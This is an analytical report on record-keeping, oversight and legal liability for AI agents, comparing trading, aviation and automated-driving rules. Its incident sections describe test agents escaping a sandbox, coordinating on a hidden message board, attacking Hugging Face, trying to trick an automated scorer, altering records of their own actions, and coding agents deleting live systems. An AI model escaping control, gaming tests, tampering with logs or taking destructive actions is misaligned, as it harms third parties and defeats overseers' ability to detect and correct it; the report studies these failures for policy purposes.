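In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokerage firms, made AI agents a new focus of its annual oversight report for 2026, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains. FINRA's report describes ways for firms to monitor generative AI, such as logging prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post on FINRA's website, Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that firms are beginning to explore. He warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace. But the post creates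 no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules still apply whatever technology a firm uses.

Those rules leave brokers unsure what to keep. In *AI compliance*, a discussion among lawyers and a recordkeeping specialist, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say that whether AI output is a record that a firm must retain depends on its use. A chatbot's messages to customers almost certainly count as records, but it is much less clear whether an agent's internal work does. Many firms accept the risk of not capturing that work, and some store it for longer in their ordinary office software. A broker might therefore have an exact record of an agent's order to sell 10,000 shares but no record of the documents the agent read beforehand.

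In November, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents. In its 2027 report, FINRA again draws attention to agents and asks brokers to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

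### Flight recorders and investigations without blame

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, control inputs and whether the autopilot is on. US rules require at least 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002, and the recorder must keep the last 25 hours of operation. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the crew's speech, radio traffic and warning sounds. For many years it had to keep only the last two hours of audio, and it recorded over anything older.

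A two-hour cockpit voice recording is often too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the accident. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour voice recorders and gave airlines until 2030 to fit them to existing aircraft. The EU already requires 25 hours on newer large airliners.

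Aviation law also gives pilots an immediate way to take control. Under US design rules for large aircraft, each pilot must have a control that quickly disengages the autopilot, and the aircraft must warn both pilots when it disengages. This relies on two trained people in the cockpit who can fly the aircraft themselves.

An independent body reads the flight recorders after an accident. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of the investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. EU law requires every member state to have an investigation authority that is independent of aviation regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has this role. Courts cannot admit the Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in claims for damages, but the parties can use its factual findings.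 Other rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings. Pilots and airlines therefore have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators, and injured passengers can still sue.

After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, investigators could use its flight data recorder to connect what the aircraft's software received, what it did and how the pilots responded. The recorder held the readings of a faulty sensor, the software's repeated commands to push the nose down, and the pilots' attempts to pull it up again. It also held data from the previous day's flight, on which another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely.

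Nine days after the first crash, the US aviation regulator ordered a change to the flight manual but let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying with the same software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the software issued similar commands, killing 157 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. Investigators can use recorder data to identify a dangerous system quickly, but someone with the authority to stop the system still has to act.

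### Data storage in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It took effect in January 2021 and requires a data storage system that records who was in control. The system makes an entry each time the driver switches the automation on or off and each time the car asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. It also records detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry includes the time, the reason where relevant and the software version. The system must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, before overwriting the oldest.

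The regulation also requires the car to slow down and stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The driver must have at least ten seconds to respond, except in a severe failure. In 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules that also cover driverless vehicles. The draft keeps the data storage requirement and adds duties for manufacturers to run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use.

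Regulation 157 leaves access to the data largely to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the position and time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. Authorities that deal with traffic offences can demand the data. So can another person involved in an accident, such as an injured cyclist, if they can credibly show that they need it for a legal claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

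A separate part of the Act covers vehicles that drive without anyone at the wheel. The vehicle's keeper must store data on near-accidents, unplanned manoeuvres and interventions from outside, and give it to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. If the vehicle cannot pass an obstacle without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a way round, and the supervisor decides whether to permit the manoeuvre.

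The United States relies more on reports after a crash. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The 2025 version of the order requires serious crashes to be reported within five days. An injured person has less access to crash data than in Germany. Under federal law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others usually need consent or a court order to get it. A family suing Tesla over a fatal crash in Florida had to hire an expert to recover some of the data.

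A company might also report only part of what its records contain. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which the car's video showed. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA could penalize the omission because it violated the reporting order, and could prove it with the video.

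### The sector rules compared

| Rules | What triggers the duty | What the operator records or reports | How long or how soon | Who may read it | Who or what can stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access and broker record rules | A broker's direct access to an exchange; the record duties apply to brokers generally | Terms and time of each order; description of the controls | Three years for most order records; for the description, until three years after the broker last uses it | The SEC and FINRA | Automatic limits, and the broker's staff |
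| EU algorithmic trading rules | Software that sets any part of an order, beyond choosing where to send it | For high-frequency traders, every order and the person or algorithm responsible | Five years | Financial supervisors | Automatic limits, and staff with the kill function |
| Airliner recorder rules | Operating an airliner | Flight measurements and cockpit sound | Last 25 hours of data; 2 to 25 hours of sound | Accident investigators; courts in limited cases | Either pilot |
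| UN Regulation 157, with German law | Installing automated driving; a change of control prompts an entry | Changes of control, takeover requests and faults, with the time; in Germany, also the position | 2,500 entries under the UN rule; six months in Germany, or three years after an accident | In Germany, traffic authorities and people with a claim | The driver; the car stops itself if the driver does not respond |
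| US crash reporting order | A crash within 30 seconds of the system being on | A description of the crash | Within five days if serious | NHTSA, which publishes much of the data | The order does not say |

None of these duties depends on whether the machine makes an important decision about someone's job, loan or insurance. A broker must check even an order for ten shares, and an airliner records even an uneventful flight. A law modelled on the trading rules could therefore apply whenever an agent deletes a live database, which Colorado's and California's laws on automated decisions do not cover.

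### Which features suit AI agents

Limits on individual actions would be the easiest to transfer to AI agents, because they work even when nobody understands why the software acted. A company could block any payment above 1,000 euros, or disable an agent after 50 refusals in an hour until a named employee turned it back on. It could also compare the task with the result, which Knight's router did not do. If an agent had permission to delete 10,000 test records and tried to delete 2 million, a check on the number would be enough to stop it, even if the software could not tell test data from customers' orders.

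But these limits catch actions that are too large, too frequent or repeated. An agent could wrongly refuse a single home insurance claim without reaching any of these limits. A trading program can compare a price with the market price a moment earlier, but there is no such reference for the correct decision on a claim. Trading software and autopilots have narrow tasks, so engineers can define an abnormal action in advance. If an agent handled both insurance claims and job applications, the company would need different limits for each task, and its staff would have to foresee what could go wrong in both.

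A car can usually stop in its lane, and an airliner has pilots who can take over, but an office agent halfway through a task may have no safe state to stop in. The German rule for driverless vehicles suits agents better than a simple kill switch. It requires the vehicle to reach a safe state first, then give a person a specific proposal and the information needed to judge it. For the claims agent, a queue of unsent refusal letters would serve as the safe state. The insurer would also have to decide what happens if its claims supervisor never reviews the queue, just as a car is designed to stop when its driver does not respond. Leaving a letter in the queue is safer than sending it after a day, though a customer waiting for money would still need an answer.

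Agreed data formats would suit part of an AI agent's log. Every tool call has a time, a tool, the details sent and a reply, so a regulator could standardise those fields as the EU did for trading orders. It could not standardise the contents of a customer's letter or a photograph of a wet floor. The duty to compare records with those of other companies is more promising. The fraud-score company and the insurer's bank each have their own record of what the agent asked them to do, so comparing those records with the insurer's log would reveal a gap in it.

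The system of licences would be harder to reproduce for AI agents. Exchanges accept orders only from approved firms, so the SEC could place its controls at a point that every order has to pass. An airline that falsified its flight data could lose the right to fly. But anyone with a computer can run an AI agent, and its tool calls reach thousands of unrelated services. Banks could check agents' payments in a similar way to exchanges, but no comparable checkpoint exists for deleted files or rejected job applicants. Oversight is easier where the company using the agent already has a licence. An insurance supervisor, for example, knows which insurers to inspect and could require them to keep records of their AI agents' work without first creating a register of agents.

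Independent investigation suits some agent failures much better than others. If an agent deleted the orders of hundreds of shops, everyone affected would notice, and an investigator could start with the logs and backups. If an insurer's agent wrongly refused claims, each customer would see only one letter and might assume it was correct, so an investigator who waited for an accident might never hear of the refusals. The EU trading rules are a better model for finding such errors. They require firms to run surveillance software that searches all their orders for signs of market manipulation and can replay past trading. An insurer could likewise search its agent's refusals for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in one postcode, and have a person reopen a sample of the claims.

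## What could investigators establish after recent agent incidents?

No authority investigates AI agent failures the way independent bodies investigate air accidents. When an agent causes damage, outsiders learn what happened only if a company kept the relevant records, somebody read them and the company agreed to share the results. Three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 tested this arrangement.

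In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.

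### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Together with Hugging Face's own disclosures, it makes it fairly clear when each company learned what.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
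| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of an internal service; it takes the service offline and preserves the stored data |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face peaks; OpenAI does not know about it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
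| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the breach. The staff who handled the June alert identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the events of 5 July as a security problem in one service, fixed it and let the tests restart. OpenAI admits some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

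Hugging Face began its investigation with its own logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed in hours a timeline that would usually take days. Its 23-page report in late July put the number of events at about 17,600. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that report with how little OpenAI had published by then.

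The company almost couldn't analyse its own logs. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. From the logs, the company could work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. It could also tell that the intruder was an autonomous system, but not which model powered it.

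The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. But when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it already had transcripts in which its agents discussed their attack on Hugging Face as they carried it out.

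### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

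The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face's logs did not, and this changed the explanation of the attack. After a conference presentation by OpenAI staff, Küsters wrote in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the aim was to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents also wrote that their actions were out of bounds, but continued. An agent's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of why it acted, but a log of network traffic could not have supported the finding about the agents' aim.

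OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the design of the test was one cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board.

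OpenAI chose the period the reviewers examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's scope left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The review is strong evidence about how the agents behaved in one week, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

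The reviewers substantially revised their conclusions each time they returned and got more access. They had planned to stay for two days, and at first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They ended up returning twice and received a much broader set. They could not run the internal research model that drove about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the reviewers say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

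Even the full set of transcripts had gaps. It gave a start and end time for each run but not for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate those. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and the reviewers think they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board during the week. They also found that agents tried to alter records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts.

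No person could have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The reviewers relied on AI agents to search it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time. The reviewers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Investigators will probably have the same problem whenever hundreds of agents work together for days. A law that gives an authority access to logs would also have to give it the means to analyse them, preferably with a model from another company.

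### Which steps the law required

No AI law in force required OpenAI to log each run. The EU AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet and will not cover a developer's internal security tests. OpenAI kept detailed transcripts because it uses them to train and evaluate its models.

California's SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mission Local reported that an official from the state's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if its conduct also demonstrates a materially increased risk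 of catastrophe. An attack on a company by hundreds of agents could therefore fall outside the law.

SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The state receives the developer's conclusions but not the transcripts or alerts behind them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

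EU law is less settled here. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Küsters points out that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. On that reading, the internal research model was exempt. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the exemption may not cover the whole attack.

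OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission about a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as required.

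No AI law required an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI agreed the terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July and could have refused to let them in. It also chose to publish the technical report. No AI law required it to disclose its role, which it did on 21 July, but it probably had little practical choice because Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI. If an agent damaged a company with poorer logs, its developer might be free to say nothing. Hugging Face reported the breach to the police and the public. Data breach laws might have required notices if the agents had reached personal data, and the company was still checking on 16 July whether they had.

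Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted theirs, though they might have disclosed this anyway. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

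METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. When METR reviewed the Hugging Face attack, it could neither run the models nor study their training data. If companies can decline such investigations, however, the proposal would be least effective at the developers that most need investigating.

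### What a logging duty would have changed

A duty to log every action would have improved the investigation. It could have required developers to timestamp each tool call and store copies of the logs where restarting the test environment could not erase them, leaving reviewers much less to reconstruct. It could also have required developers to attach an identifier to their agents' traffic, though an agent that has escaped its environment may bypass the system that adds it.

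Such a duty would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had the transcripts, and its monitoring tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. But it had no system that read the transcripts during these tests, no rule about who had to be told of a warning, and no rule requiring staff to stop a test when they could not explain what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff found that the suspicious activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it.

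According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitor, because OpenAI says in its summary post that it used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this type of behaviour. No system would have had that advantage in July. A fairer test would be whether the monitor catches a kind of misbehaviour that its designers have not seen.

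Staff also need to act quickly once an alert arrives. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the first alert. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face had a similar weakness. The intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

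To prevent a repeat, lawmakers would therefore need to regulate monitoring and response as well as records. They could require that a person or software examine high-risk runs in progress, that warnings reach someone with authority to stop the run, and that the company record its reason whenever it lets a flagged run continue. Recording the reason would be a small addition to a log, but it would have given investigators evidence about the decision of 27 June, which the outside review was not allowed to examine.

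### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, involved its coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times, as quoted by The Standard, reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a role that someone had configured with the wrong access. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company calls the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false".

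The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon agrees that access was the problem and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The accounts differ on whether to call the agent's choice a cause. An engineer with excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might not have thought it a sensible way to fix the problem. Amazon's explanation accounts for the agent's ability to delete the environment but not for its decision to do so.

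Outsiders cannot settle the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. The internal report might contain the instruction that the engineers gave Kiro, the steps it took and any warning it displayed. People inside the company have read it, but the company alone decides whether anyone else may. No AI law required Amazon to share it. The harm was small enough that most regulators would not have asked for it, although investigating a small outage can reveal a fault before it affects something more important.

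### The database that an agent deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used an access key that PocketOS had created for another purpose. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation.

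This time, investigators could establish the main facts within days because there was one decisive request, the harm was obvious, and two of the companies involved published first-hand accounts. The hosting company Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that it received a valid request and carried it out at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request directly. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

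Crane's and Railway's accounts differ on two points that PocketOS could not have resolved from its own records. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the latest usable copy was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data and says the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Crane also complained that every access key had unlimited permissions. Railway says narrower keys existed, but admits that its design steered customers towards the broadest kind. An investigator who relied on Crane's account alone would have overstated the loss and somewhat misunderstood the cause.

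Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's "confession". Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken. But the agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to an accusing question. A transcript of the run would be better evidence. Investigators could use it to check parts of the confession, including whether the agent had read Railway's documentation before acting and whether anyone had asked it to delete anything. The agent's claim to have guessed is much harder to verify.

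As with Kiro, the remedies were limits on what an agent can do. A delay before deletion would have made the mistake harmless even if nobody had been watching. A narrower access key would have stopped the request. A complete log would not have prevented the deletion, because nobody could have read it and intervened in nine seconds.

The rental businesses also could not have used a log of the agent's actions to find out who was collecting a car on Saturday morning. Crane spent that day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

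## Can an injured person prove what an agent did?

If one of the car rental businesses had sued over the bookings that PocketOS's agent deleted, it would normally have had to prove that someone was at fault or a product was defective, that it suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused the damage. The damage would have been easy to show. Proving the fault or defect and its link to the damage depended on the agent's permissions, its instructions and the requests it sent, and the business had no record of these.

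Most people whom an agent harms would be in the same position. According to the legal publisher Chambers, manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure, which has long held back claims over sophisticated technology. EU lawmakers have made existing evidence easier to obtain, and California has stopped companies from blaming the software, but neither change requires a company to create a record.

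### What a claimant has to show

A company is at fault if it fails to take reasonable care, for example by giving an agent an access key that can delete live data when the task needs only test data. A defect concerns the product itself. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out two tests that Florida courts use for a defect. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A 48-hour delay before deletion would be a good candidate for such a design. A claimant could suggest it without seeing a log, but might need the log to prove that the agent, rather than an employee, deleted the data.

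Some claimants can win without knowing what the agent did. The customer with water damage can sue the insurer for 4,000 euros under the policy, and the court will decide whether the policy covers the damage, regardless of why the agent refused the claim. A rejected job applicant has no such contract and, to win a discrimination case, needs at least some evidence that the agent treated similar people better. The employer or the software company holds that evidence.

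### A proposal to make missing logs count

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, recommended in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that producers build logging into a technology if the information is typically essential for establishing whether one of its risks caused the harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information and the effect on privacy. The group would have required logs from automated cars but not from a talking doll, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than the log could prevent.

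If the log was missing, or the company refused to give the victim reasonable access to it, the court would presume that the missing information would have proved the victim's point. The company could rebut this presumption with other evidence. The experts' example is a collision between two automated cars, which normally exchange signals about which should go first. If the injured owner sued and the other owner refused to disclose her car's data, the court would presume that her car had signalled the victim's car to go first and then gone ahead anyway. If her car had never recorded the data, she would have to compensate the victim but could recover the money from the manufacturer.

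The presumption covers only what the missing log would have shown. If the employer had no log of the run, a job applicant who alleged that an agent had rejected them because of a career break would not have to prove that reason. They would still have to prove the rest of their claim, including their loss.

The experts also proposed a rule that depends less on logs. A company that uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper would be liable for harm the system causes, as it would be if the helper had caused it. A court could compare the result with what a competent person would have done. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, the patient can show that something went wrong without seeing the robot's software. The comparison works less well for an agent that rejects 480 of 500 applicants, since a competent recruiter might have rejected most of them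 too.

The group's report was not binding, and the EU later adopted parts of it in two separate laws. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, but it does not specify what courts should presume if those logs are missing. The revised Product Liability Directive includes presumptions but does not require logging.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, whether or not they were careless, and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Claimants will sue under these national laws, so if a country misses the deadline,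 they may have to rely on older, weaker rules for a while.

Suppose a consumer buys an agent in 2027 to tidy an online photo collection, and it deletes ten years of family pictures. The consumer sues the manufacturer. Under Article 9, the consumer must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when an agent's transcript runs to millions of words.

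If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the consumer proves an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. If the consumer has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

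Another presumption applies when a claimant has received the evidence but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then only has to show that the one they cannot prove is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure duty is weak because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer that kept no log could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. On that reading, it would be better off than a competitor that kept a log and withheld it. The consumer could still argue that the claim is difficult to prove without a log, but would need other evidence that a defect was likely. For high-risk agents, the consumer might eventually argue that a missing log breaches the AI Act's safety rules. The manufacturer would reply that logging rules are meant to help people investigate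 damage, not to prevent it.

Article 9 applies to the defendant, who under this directive is usually the manufacturer. But if a business runs the agent on its own computers, that business may have the only log. It would be liable as a manufacturer only in certain cases, for example if it developed the agent for its own use or substantially modified it before putting it into service.

Most of the harm that office agents are likely to cause falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. The deleted photographs would qualify, but a refused insurance claim would not, because the loss is purely financial. A rejected job application usually would not qualify either. The rental businesses could not use the directive to claim for their lost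 bookings, because these were professional data.

Claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In most cases, they must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than either period.

### A withdrawn directive and a barred defence

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover cases where someone was at fault. The Council of the European Union described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims for damage caused by AI systems. It would have covered careless users of AI as well as developers, so it was more relevant to an employer or insurer that runs an agent. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against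 a careless deployer therefore still depend mainly on national law. Even under the proposal, the disclosure rules would have covered only high-risk systems and evidence that the company already had.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, addresses a different obstacle. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

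If an agent deleted a live database that held the orders of hundreds of shops, AB 316 would stop the software company from escaping liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the hosting company's design was to blame. AB 316 does not give the shops the information they would need to answer these arguments. For the first, they would need to know whether the agent had tried something similar before and whether anyone had noticed. For the second, they would need the exact request that the agent sent.

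The law firm Baker McKenzie says that general agency law also tends to hold companies responsible for their agents. An employer can be liable for what an employee does within the scope of the employee's authority. For software, the question is what permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave it. The firm advises companies to build in logs from the start, which is sound advice, but AB 316 does not require it.

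### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Even when a machine creates a record, an injured person may have trouble getting it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

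Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car in the crash immediately sent Tesla a package of data showing what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, Tesla produced some video and logs but said it could not find this package. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent it.

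In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That October, five and a half years after the crash, a hacker working for them examined a copy of the contents and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He used the data to make a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path through the place where the couple were standing.

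The plaintiffs then asked the court to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as established. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both requests in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their legal and expert costs related to the missing data.

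Under the EU directive, the court in a similar dispute would presume a defect if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had. This would apply whether the failure was deliberate or careless, so the claimant would not have to prove bad faith. That gives a company a much stronger reason to search its servers properly, though the presumption might have little effect if the evidence turned up before trial, as it did here.

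In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the driver, McGee, overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

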